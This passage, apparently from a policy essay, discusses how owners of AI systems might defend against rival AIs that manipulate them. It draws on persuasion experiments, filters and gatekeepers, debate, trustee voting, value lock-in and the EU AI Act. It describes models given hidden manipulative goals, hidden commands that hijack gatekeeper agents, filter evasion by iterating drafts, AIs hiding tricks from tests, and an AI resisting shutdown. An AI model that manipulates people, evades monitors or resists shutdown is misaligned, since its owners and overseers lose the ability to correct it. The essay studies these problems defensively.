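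Finally, the founder can put her original question to several independent advisers, without showing them the forty facts, and see whether they reach the same conclusion. If she asks them only to check the facts, they will all approve. Like the foundation's trustees, advisers protect her less if they aren't independent, and three who use the same AI model may all make the same mistake. This check can also mislead her when she is right and her advisers share a prejudice.

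Even a fairly good test will produce many false alarms if manipulation is uncommon. Suppose that 10 of an owner's 100 changes of mind come from manipulation, and that a test catches 60% of those but also flags 20% of the rest. It will flag 6 manipulated changes and 18 sound ones. If she acts only when a second, independent test with the same error rates agrees, she will be left with about 4 manipulated changes and 4 sound ones, and will miss more than 6 of the 10 manipulated changes. These rates are invented, but if real tests are similar, they seem better suited to delaying large, irreversible decisions than to blocking arguments. An owner can live with a false alarm that delays her by a month, but she would lose many good arguments if her AI blocked every one that failed a test.

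### What Google DeepMind measured

Developers have to test a model on many people before they release it, without knowing whom it will later try to influence. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and answered again. They could then act on their view, sometimes in ways that appeared to risk their own bonus.

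About a third of the participants read cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave the other version the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

| Subject | What people decided | How the AI compared with the cards |
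|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy | Changed more opinions and won more petition signatures, but not more donations |
| Finance | How to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one | Changed more opinions and led more people to invest their bonus |
| Health | Which of two food supplements to choose | Reversed more opinions only when told to manipulate, with no clear effect on behavior |

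In the health experiments, the version with no instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing opinions. The baseline may again be the problem, because the health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which would make any AI look weaker. People also found the model repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

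The researchers also had another AI look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version, yet the two were often about equally persuasive. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of opinion and attacks on other groups with more, though these are only correlations.

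A developer could therefore remove most of the obvious manipulation from a model without making it much less persuasive. The forty facts contain none of the eight cues, so they would pass this kind of check. They are also much like the one-sided cards the researchers used for comparison. The experiments measured what conversation with AI adds to one-sided information, so they did not measure any harm that such information does by itself.

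Automated detection is also less reliable on borderline cases. The AI judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but only 57.3% of the time on difficult ones. The researchers filled the difficult set with borderline replies that an earlier version had flagged, so 57.3% isn't the judge's normal accuracy. But a rival that knew about the judge would try to produce borderline replies.

Results from one place or subject also did not reliably predict results in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States. The experiments used only text, and the researchers left highly personalized attacks and companionship for future work. These are two of the most likely ways a rival would approach a wealthy owner.

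### When a developer has to act

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April 2026, sets a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory because research on it has only begun.

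An early-warning level is supposed to alert the company before a model reaches the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the company must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. The company itself judges whether the safety case is adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

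The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. This is reasonable for a public propaganda campaign, but less reassuring if a rival uses a stolen model to convert a few owners privately, because the slow pace then helps the rival avoid notice.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework covers severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It also thought that many problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. It continued to address these problems through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns,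 and investigations of influence operations.

OpenAI's reasoning is defensible for a single message or even an election, since it is hard to trace a specific severe harm to either. But the criteria suit sudden disasters better than a gradual transfer of influence. Converting one founder with $10 billion would fall well below the limit. Converting twenty more, one at a time, would also fall below it each time, but the twenty-one conversions together would redirect $210 billion.

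Public reporting on manipulation is at an early stage. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on the human experiments. That model's system card reported some of the results, but the figures on how often the model used manipulative cues came out later, in the paper by Akbulut and colleagues. They noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also discuss manipulation or related risks in documents about their models, but that testing standards are only starting to develop. Without a common test, an owner can't compare one company's assistant with another's. A rival that trains its own persuader doesn't have to publish any results.

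## Guarding what reaches the owner

A rival can't manipulate an owner with messages that never reach her. The strictest protections are hard to live with because they cut off nearly all contact. Looser ones are easier, but somebody has to recognize manipulation when it arrives.

### Cutting off contact

Christiano's strictest option was for people to talk only in tightly controlled settings. The foundation's founder, for example, could live and work with twenty people she trusts and leave her AI to deal with everyone else. Letters, calls and companion apps would no longer reach her, so a rival would have to corrupt her AI or one of the twenty.

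The rival may have converted someone in the group before it is closed to outsiders. If each of the 20 members has a 1% chance of being a convert by then, there is an 18% chance that the group contains at least one. That person would have the founder's attention every day, with no outsiders to contradict them.

Isolation would also keep out the auditor with bad news about the vaccine program, and an owner who hears from nobody can't coordinate with the rest of a coalition. Isolation makes more sense as an emergency measure. In a later exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano suggested that people could put off deliberating about their values until after a period of very rapid technological change. He wasn't sure they would wait, because they might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from manipulation there. He also asked whether communities could trust one another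 again afterward, but he worried more about the arguing.

### Restricted channels

An owner can stay in touch with the world but limit the format of what she receives. Suppose grant applicants can send the foundation only their answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are only 1,024 ways to fill in that form, so a rival gains little by searching for the most persuasive one. A 200-word letter would give the rival far more possibilities than it could ever try. But the form also leaves applicants no room to explain an idea that the foundation hasn't thought of.

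She can also limit who may contact her. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms already use identity checks to control access, and expect such controls to tighten as AI becomes more powerful. An identity check can confirm that the founder's nephew sent a message, but it can't show how he came to believe it. If a rival has persuaded him, he will pass the check and repeat the rival's argument to her.

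Christiano suggested a narrower restriction, in which the owner tells her AI not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. It would draw new moral ideas from carefully chosen sources. The founder's AI could then use a stranger's letter to find a cheaper vaccine supplier, but not to reconsider what her money is for. However, whoever chooses the trusted sources gains a good deal of influence over her values.

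### Slower and shorter messages

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and reply length. An owner's software could impose a similar limit by holding each reply for a minute and a half and delivering only about 50 words. This would give only partial protection, because the limit removed only about 30% of the AI's effect, and the slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points.

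Participants also rated the slower version's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they learned less from it, by a similar margin, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7 points. They also found it more like a person. Slowing a companion that relies on affection might therefore reduce its influence less than slowing one that relies on facts, and a companion that pretends to be human could even gain influence.

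A limit on how fast information reaches an owner has to cover everything she receives combined, because a rival with a hundred accounts could otherwise send a hundred short, slow messages. The limit also delays honest advisers, which matters if the owner has ten minutes to respond to a cyberattack.

### What a filter blocks

An AI gatekeeper reads messages before the owner does and decides which ones to deliver. Simple versions already exist. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), banks use AI to flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds, and email providers use similar tools to catch phishing. Victims of these crimes usually complain, which gives developers examples for training these tools, but a converted owner may never complain.

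Suppose 10,000 messages arrive for the founder and 1% of them are manipulative. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will stop 95 attacks and miss 5. It will also block 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Although the filter classifies 95% of all messages correctly, 84% of the messages it blocks are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common.

| Share of messages that are manipulative | Share of attacks caught | Share of harmless messages blocked | Attacks missed | Harmless messages blocked | Harmless share of everything blocked |
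|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 5 | 495 | 84% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | 70% | 0.5% | 30 | 50 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 0 or 1 | 500 | 98% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how effective the attacks are. If each manipulative message that gets through has an independent 2% chance of changing the founder's values, she has only a 13% chance of reading all 100 without this happening. With the filter in the top row, which lets five through, that chance is 90%. This may be worth losing 495 harmless letters, especially if her staff can find them and pass them on. But at five minutes each, reading the 590 blocked messages would take the staff about 49 hours and expose them to the 95 attacks.

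These rates also hold only if the rival doesn't adapt. If it has a copy of the filter and each new draft has a 5% chance of passing, 60 drafts give it a 95% chance of finding one that does. Keeping the filter secret makes this harder, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the filter blocks.

### Recognizing a message designed to persuade

In his exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker writes many drafts and sends the one it expects to mislead the founder most, an equally capable gatekeeper can predict how it will mislead her when the message arrives, and warn her about the mistake she is likely to make.

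Wei Dai was thinking of an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics. Suppose a friend's AI writes to the founder in the friend's name for years, always choosing the natural-sounding remark that moves her furthest toward growth. Christiano thought a gatekeeper would notice after a few such remarks that the errors all pushed the same way. But he saw that it might be unable to tell whether someone was steering the conversation or honest reasoning favored growth. The gatekeeper can't see the remarks that the attacker considered and rejected.

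Wei Dai also considered a filter that predicts what a person would naturally say and flags anything unusual. Christiano had in mind a filter that judges a message by its effects, not by who seems to have written it. Wei Dai's version shows how filtering could go wrong even without an attack. If the friend changes his mind after honest reflection, his own AI may warn him that the founder's filter will flag him as suspicious if he tells her, so he keeps quiet. Wei Dai feared that moral progress would then depend more on what filters predict than on what people think. If the filters were wrong, people might not be able to work together to fix them, because any proposal to change a filter could itself be an attack.

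### The filter as a target

A rival that can't get past a gatekeeper may try to control it. The gatekeeper reads everything the rival sends, so hidden commands like those that fooled some shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market might work on it too. A corrupted gatekeeper could deliver the rival's letters and block the accountant's warning, and the founder might not notice. If a thousand owners use the same gatekeeper, one successful attack could reach all of them.

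Davidson would keep many detectors narrow and shortsighted to make it harder for them to conspire with other AIs, and would have people check random samples of their work. Checking 100 of a gatekeeper's decisions gives a 63% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of them, but only a 10% chance if the fault affects 0.1%. A corrupted gatekeeper may need to suppress only one warning, and Davidson acknowledged that random checks would probably miss an AI that lies very rarely, when the stakes are high.

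In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano imagined a slower failure. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, and for a time the warnings lead to real improvements. But watchdogs trained to find frightening stories can always find some, and as the world gets harder to understand, people can't tell which are true. Some AI auditors report no problem, while more skeptical ones always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way that people understand. An owner could end up in the same position if her gatekeeper flags hundreds of harmless messages and she can't judge its reasons.

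Even a gatekeeper that works well gives power to whoever controls it. The company that supplies it can decide which arguments count as manipulation. If the founder controls it alone, a charming companion may talk her into turning it off. A coalition could run one gatekeeper for all its members, but a rival that won over the coalition's leaders would decide what everyone hears. The founder could choose the supplier herself and have an outsider audit the blocked messages, so a rival would have to deceive both of them.

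### An adviser on the other side

The owner's AI can deliver a message and argue against it instead of blocking it. AI researchers have developed a formal version of this called debate, which Davidson discusses as a defense. Developers reward a critic AI for convincing a person that another AI is being manipulative. The person hears both sides, so no gatekeeper decides for her, but she may have to spend an hour with the critic for every hour she spends with a persuader.

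A critic can also test what an AI claims about its own reasons. In the cross-examination that Davidson describes, investigators copy the AI as it was just before it answered and change one relevant fact. Suppose the founder's adviser claims to recommend growth because growth reduces child deaths. Investigators could ask a copy the same question, but give it evidence that growth has no effect on child deaths. If the copy still recommends growth, the adviser probably had some other reason. The test requires access to the adviser, which a supplier might grant but a hostile rival would not.

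Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that AI can persuade people to reject conspiracy theories, but also to adopt them. An opposing adviser is therefore only as trustworthy as whoever directs it. Davidson also worried that people might be unable to judge a debate about unfamiliar technology, and that very persuasive AIs on both sides might manipulate them.

An adviser that only checks facts has less power to mislead but also protects the owner less. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If a third of the 37 claims in a typical conversation were false, a perfect fact-checker would still let through about 25 true ones, twice as many claims as the slowed-down AI made.

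### Labels and warnings

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI takes little effort, and some early research suggested that it might help. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured changes in people's views directly and found that policy messages shifted them by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, yet labels had no significant effect on how much people's views changed or how accurate they thought the message was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) did find an effect on perceived accuracy, but only limited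 effects beyond that.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a simple label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked about policy with a chatbot that used one of the most persuasive strategies from the earlier *Levers* study. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. People probably learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of participants in every group recognized that they had talked with an AI.

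A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. The chatbot moved this group by only 6.3 points. These participants silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't become noticeably angrier or leave sooner. Of the protections researchers have tested here, this one worked best, halving the effect without blocking any messages.

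But the disclosure worked because it was true and specific, and a rival won't reveal its real instructions. A gatekeeper could try to infer a message's purpose, but a wrong guess would turn the owner against an honest adviser. The disclosure also made participants think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may grow used to such notices, and their experiment measured opinions only right after the conversation.

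Warnings seem to do less against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel they had had, and the chatbot always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) and made them less inclined to use it again. But it had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, though the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a small benefit.

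Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' labels reduce belief in false content. Those labels address claims about the world, not a person's view of herself, which is what flattery concerns. The warnings also didn't make people feel any less understood by the chatbot, and that feeling may be how flattery influences them. An owner who has read such a warning may wrongly think she is protected.

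### Teaching people to spot tricks

Teaching people in advance might help where a banner fails. Inoculation shows people weakened examples of a trick and explains how it works, so they can recognize it later. Its benefit against ordinary misinformation tends to fade over weeks or months unless people practice again. Teaching people about AI in general may not be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a short AI literacy course that failed to make people less reliant on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. They also warn that people who wrongly feel they understand a system may rely on it more.

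Inoculation also depends on there being a trick to recognize, and the forty true facts contain none of the usual ones. The founder would have to ask what her adviser had left out, and keep asking even when its advice seemed sensible.

### Finding the weaknesses first

Lessons and filters both need a list of tricks to look for. Davidson proposes using AI to compile that list before an attacker does. Researchers would train one AI to persuade people and another to detect the tricks it uses. The persuader would then have to convince people who have the detector's help, which would push it to find new tricks. Researchers would repeat this cycle until no new tricks appear, and run it again for each new generation of AI. They would release the detector but never the persuader.

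Davidson expected this process to favor the truth. Once the detector recognizes tricks that work equally well for truths and falsehoods, a persuader with a true statement does better with methods that work mainly for truths, such as careful deduction. A persuader with a false statement has to imitate those methods and can't be certain the imitation will fool the detector.

The detector could also report the probability of deception. Suppose 10% of an adviser's recommendations are deceptive, and the adviser uses a certain kind of argument three times as often in those as in honest ones. When that argument appears, the chance of deception rises from 10% to 25%. That is too low to justify rejecting the advice, but high enough to justify checking it before moving $10 billion.

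Checking one message at a time will miss an adviser that misleads by omission. Davidson suggested comparing many replies, as researchers already do to look for bias in AI. Someone could ask the founder's adviser a thousand questions about growth and its alternatives, then measure how favorably it describes each option.

Tests on strangers may not reveal what works on one particular person. Davidson preferred to test the people who oversee an AI, using statements like those they judge in their normal work. For the foundation, that would mean letting an AI try to manipulate the founder, and she might reasonably refuse. A misaligned AI might also hide its best tricks during the tests. Later experiments have built parts of the cycle. The *Levers* study trained AI to be more persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for manipulative cues, but neither used a persuader to improve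 a detector.

The most serious objection is that the research could produce the attack it is supposed to prevent. Davidson would train the persuader in a secure setting, but he acknowledged that powerful techniques could leak before anyone had defenses against them. One commenter had trouble thinking of anyone to trust with the results, and asked how the public could learn to resist the techniques without also learning to use them. Davidson compared the project to finding and patching flaws in software. A company can patch millions of computers overnight, but training millions of people takes much longer. A stolen technique would keep working on anyone who had neither the training nor a detector.

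## Changing how the AI takes its owner's instructions

No filter will catch all manipulation, so an owner also needs protections that still work after a rival has manipulated her. She can have her AI act more slowly on her instructions, wait for other people to agree, or disregard some of what she says. Most of these protections don't require anyone to recognize manipulation, but they restrain her just as much when she is right.

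### Waiting before large transfers

Suppose the foundation's AI holds every transfer above $50 million for six months and then asks the founder to confirm it. If she ordered the transfer because of a forged market study, an auditor has six months to expose the forgery. Her enthusiasm may also fade in that time, unless the rival has permanently changed her values or talks to her every day.

A rival could avoid the wait by asking for $49 million every month, which adds up to $588 million a year. The limit therefore has to cover the total that goes to a recipient and its associates, and the AI has to find out who those associates are. An exception for emergencies would give the rival a reason to fake an emergency.

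An owner who has to wait may also miss a good bargain. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that some deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. In one example, the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with one. If every tenfold increase matters equally to them, each should value that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share would give each of them 5,000. Once one side has won, it has little reason to share. An owner who has to wait six months will miss any such bargain that is available for only three.

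### Averaging an owner's wishes

The AI could instead act on what its owner has wanted over several years. Suppose the founder says each month how much the foundation should give to a research fund that year, and the AI uses the average of her last 60 answers. She usually says $100 million. If a rival gets her to say $6.1 billion once, the average rises to $200 million. The median, or middle answer, stays at $100 million until about half of her answers have changed, which takes two and a half years.

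The same delay applies when she has changed her mind for good reasons. Many decisions also can't be averaged, since the AI can't both keep a factory and sell it. Averaging protects her best against quick manipulation by a rival, and much less against a companion that has steered her for five years, because by then the companion has influenced all 60 answers.

### Seven trustees

If several people share control, a rival gains nothing by converting the founder alone. Suppose the AI makes a large transfer only when five of seven trustees approve it, and a rival has a 10% chance of turning each one. There are 21 ways to choose five trustees from seven, so if the trustees decide independently, the chance of turning at least five is

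21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018

or about 0.02%. But a rival that turns three trustees can block any decision, because only four remain to vote for it. The chance of turning at least three is about 2.6%. Requiring more votes makes control harder to gain and blocking easier.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance that the rival gains control | Trustees needed to block | Chance that the rival can block |
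|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 4 | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2 | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 1 | 52% |

The harm from blocking a vote depends on what the AI does when the trustees can't agree. If it repeats last year's grants, a blocked vote may do little harm. If it follows the rival's advisory service, blocking votes is as useful to the rival as controlling them. A rival may also want to block a particular vote, such as one to join other foundations in acting against it.

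All of these figures assume that the rival has to persuade each trustee separately. If one message persuades either all seven or none, the rival gains control with probability 10%, the same as with a single trustee. Even a little dependence removes most of the protection. If the trustees respond as a group in one case out of ten and independently otherwise, the chance of control is about 1%, nearly 60 times the independent figure. Adding an eighth trustee who relies on the same AI for advice would therefore help much less than giving the first seven different advisers.

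### Limits set in advance

The founder can also limit her future decisions while she still trusts her own judgment. Forethought suggests that society could bar people from committing more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, which would limit the damage from a bad decision. If the foundation's AI applied a 10% cap to the total a rival and its associates could ever receive, the largest possible loss would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. The cap has to cover the lifetime total, because a cap of 10% of whatever was left each year would allow 65% to be lost in ten years.

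Russia's experience in the 1990s suggests that a cap on sales might be useful. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up extremely rich. A cap would have left the sellers with most of their claim, but it would also have kept cash from people who badly needed it.

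Forethought also considers allowing only people who understand a deal to make it. The founder who changed her mind after hearing forty true facts would probably pass that test easily. Another idea is for both sides to agree that a future AI model can cancel the deal if it was badly conceived, given what people could have known at the time. This would help the founder only if she could get her money back, and a growth maximizer will have spent it on computers unless someone else holds it until the review.

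If the founder can lift a limit, a rival will try to persuade her to lift it. If nobody can lift it, she may be unable to respond to a pandemic. She could compromise by letting herself tighten a limit immediately but loosen it only after a year.

Commitments can also expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. Intelsat built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States.

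If the founder signs away control of the foundation for 20 years instead of forever, later trustees can take it back. But the rival may be much stronger by then and able to dictate new terms. The rival would also know years ahead when to concentrate its persuasion.

### What the owner would want on reflection

An AI could also try to work out what its owner would want after careful thought and act on that instead of her latest instruction. Christiano had these preferences-on-reflection in mind when he answered Wei Dai's objection that human owners make mistakes about their own goals.

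Wei Dai feared that an AI that goes along with those mistakes would lose to its rivals, and he compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see his opponent's position improving, but he can't stop it unless he hands every move to an AI of his own that simply plays to win.

Christiano replied that an owner who understands this argument will want her AI to gather the same resources as its rivals. An AI that stuck to her worse plan would then serve her badly by her own standards. The AI could instead get into a strong position first and ask her later how to use it.

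Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using "what the owner wants" in two senses. Christiano seemed to mean small, familiar wishes, such as scheduling an appointment, when he argued that an AI would be safe, but something as broad as gaining influence when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow designs Wei Dai had in mind were steps in training, and that the finished AI would take into account everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful.

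An AI of this kind can treat the founder's statements as evidence of what she would conclude after careful thought. Suppose its initial estimate is a 10% chance that she would choose growth as her only goal. If she would, there is a 90% chance that she says so today, and if she wouldn't, there is a 5% chance. When she announces that she has chosen growth, the AI's estimate rises to 67%. But if the AI takes into account that a rival's messages would lead her to say this 90% of the time in either case, its estimate stays at 10%, because the announcement is equally likely whichever conclusion she would reach.

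Christiano later made the general argument when discussing how people might defend themselves against such messages. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way a message will move the AI's estimate, because the AI will already have allowed for any predictable effect. He admitted that nobody can define ideal deliberation, and that an attacker might know things about other people that the AI doesn't. If the founder's AI doesn't know about the rival's messages, its estimate will jump to 67%, as the rival hopes.

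The rival gains something even if the AI knows about every message. As long as the founder is under the rival's influence, her AI has to discount what she says about growth, including anything she has worked out for herself. The rival can therefore stop her from redirecting her money, though it can't choose where the money goes.

### When the AI disagrees with its owner

An AI that serves preferences-on-reflection may do the opposite of what its owner tells it. Wei Dai noted that this conflicts with corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction by people. He quoted an earlier definition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, under which a corrigible AI lets its programmers change it or switch it off, doesn't try to manipulate them, and tends to repair its off switch if the switch breaks. If the founder presses the switch but the AI believes that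 on reflection she would want it to keep running, it would have to resist being switched off to serve her reflective preferences.

Christiano answered that serving these preferences differs from being corrigible, but that the two usually go together because people want to stay informed and in control. He thought "in control" also has to mean what the owner would accept as control on reflection, since she can't always tell whether she has it.

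Wei Dai wasn't convinced that an AI could easily get this right. The AI might correctly learn that the founder wants to be able to correct it today, but wrongly conclude that she would give up this power on reflection. It might even work out what the wrong person would want on reflection. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way people would fail seemed to be by building one that isn't.

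Corrigibility lets the founder correct a faulty AI, but it also lets anyone who controls her control the AI. An AI that served her reflective preferences instead would protect her from instructions planted by a rival, but she could not correct it if it misjudged those preferences. Corrigibility seems the safer choice for now, because nobody can yet check an AI's account of what she would conclude on reflection.

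She can still get some of the benefits of both, because an AI that only refuses is less dangerous than one that acts on its own view of her interests. Her AI could decline to make a transfer it expects her to regret. But it would take no major step she hasn't asked for, and it would never resist being switched off. Switching it off leaves the $10 billion where it is, but installing a replacement is riskier because a rival could supply it, so replacing the AI should require going through the trustees and the waiting period.

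Christiano also noted that an AI doesn't have to accept correction from its owner exactly as she is. It could defer to a hypothetical version of her who is harder to manipulate, but it would then have to predict what that version would say. A more practical option would be to defer to the actual owner after she has spent a month away from everyone who wants her money.

### Fixing human values permanently

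The founder could have the AI permanently pursue her present values, so that its goal no longer depended on her. A rival would then gain nothing by changing her mind. This is the only protection that fully restores the symmetry in the strategy-stealing argument, because neither side would have an owner to persuade. But the founder would lose the freedom to decide later what her influence is for, which Christiano wanted humans to keep.

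*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that people could preserve a wide range of values in this way once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It does not argue that people will do so.

Cases would soon arise that a written list of values didn't cover, so Finnveden and colleagues proposed storing a mind that can judge new cases. This mind could be a computer emulation of the founder's brain, or an AI that had spent a long time asking her about difficult examples.

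Comparing digital copies can keep that record almost free of errors. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of a particular error, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping copies in different parts of the world would also let the record survive a local disaster.

The AI that manages the endowment has to keep learning, though, and what it learns could change its values. For a hard decision, it could start a fresh copy of the stored mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tell that copy only what it needs to know. Several copies could hear the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. If they disagree, or if a copy that knows little strongly objects to what a better-informed copy wants, someone should find out why. If the mind was stored before any rival reached the founder, she would have a version of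 herself that nobody had converted, which the retired engineer lacked.

But whoever prepares the briefing could deceive every copy at once, since the copies would share the same blind spots. Finnveden and colleagues noted that a very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from any argument that reliably causes trouble. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress. They also warned that repeatedly resetting minds could be a serious wrong if those minds matter morally.

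They were most confident that a civilization could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

Their argument assumes an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power, although they thought it plausible that stability wouldn't require one. A coalition with 99% of resources could set up such an institution, but it could also stop a growth maximizer without fixing anyone's values. The founder could fix her own AI's goal without dominating anyone. Her AI might then be as hard to convert as a maximizer, but it would be just as exposed to forged evidence and threats.

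### Moral mistakes that last forever

Wei Dai objects that people would also preserve their moral mistakes. They might write their current beliefs into their AIs to protect themselves from a volatile world, or ask their AIs to guard them against drift when nobody can reliably tell drift from philosophical progress. The warning signs in *AGI and Lock-in* have this weakness. A stored copy of a slaveholder from 1800 would strongly object to a better-informed copy that wanted to free everyone, and an institution built to preserve his values would treat the improvement as a fault.

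Fixing the owner's values in the AI can also make the effects of brief manipulation permanent. If a rival converts the founder to its cause the day before she fixes her values, her AI will serve that cause forever, even if she changes her mind back a week later.

Wei Dai guessed that people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly, for example by falling for bad ideas and having their AIs lock them in. Christiano guessed about 20%. He attributed half of that to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and thought the main danger there was the ability to lock in a poor view. He called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He thought totalitarian governments accounted for only a small part of the risk, so he was inclined to restrict some binding commitments even when people wanted to make them. Both guesses cover every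 kind of failure to deliberate well, so neither is an estimate of the loss from manipulation alone.

There is also a case for making some things permanent. Finnveden and colleagues pointed out that people may need some permanent stability to protect basic rights, or to stop anyone else from locking in bad values. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists institutions enforced by advanced AI among the lasting changes that are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. If that is right, people who refuse to make anything permanent may leave the choice to someone less careful.

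### Fixing only part

The philosopher William MacAskill wants people to make as much moral progress as possible before any values are locked in. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a critical reply, quotes his ideal of a "long reflection", in which humanity is safe from calamity and can debate its values. Persuasive rivals could be active throughout that period, so people would still need other protections.

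A coalition could lock in its procedures but leave its conclusions open. Finnveden and colleagues suggested an institution that can change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. With voting, a rival couldn't abolish the elections, but it could still try to persuade the voters.

The founder could also fix the purpose of half her endowment and keep the other half flexible. She could then lose at most $5 billion to a later conversion and permanently commit at most $5 billion to her present moral mistakes.

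A group could also gradually make its values harder to change. It could first make society stable in other ways, then commit to particular values only as it became more confident, perhaps over hundreds of years. A rival would then have no single day to target, but opponents might never find a clear moment to object.

Owners' AIs could refuse to give permanent control of resources to any system without a human owner, while owners remained free to change their minds about everything else. This ban on irreversible transfers might protect people the most while locking in very little. In the earlier model of conversion, people lost far more influence when converts handed over their resources than when converts kept them. Even this ban could be a mistake if some AIs come to deserve property of their own. *How to Make the Future Better* lists the rights of AIs among the questions that people don't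 yet have the wisdom to settle, so the ban should probably lapse after 20 years unless people renew it.

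## What the laws on manipulative AI prohibit

The founder can make her own AI slower and more careful, but only a law can stop someone else from selling or running an AI that manipulates her. The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest ban so far. China regulates chatbots that act like people, and several American states have passed narrower rules, mostly about suicide and children.

### Two bans in the EU's AI Act

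Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU finds unacceptable. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. They bind providers, who put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally.

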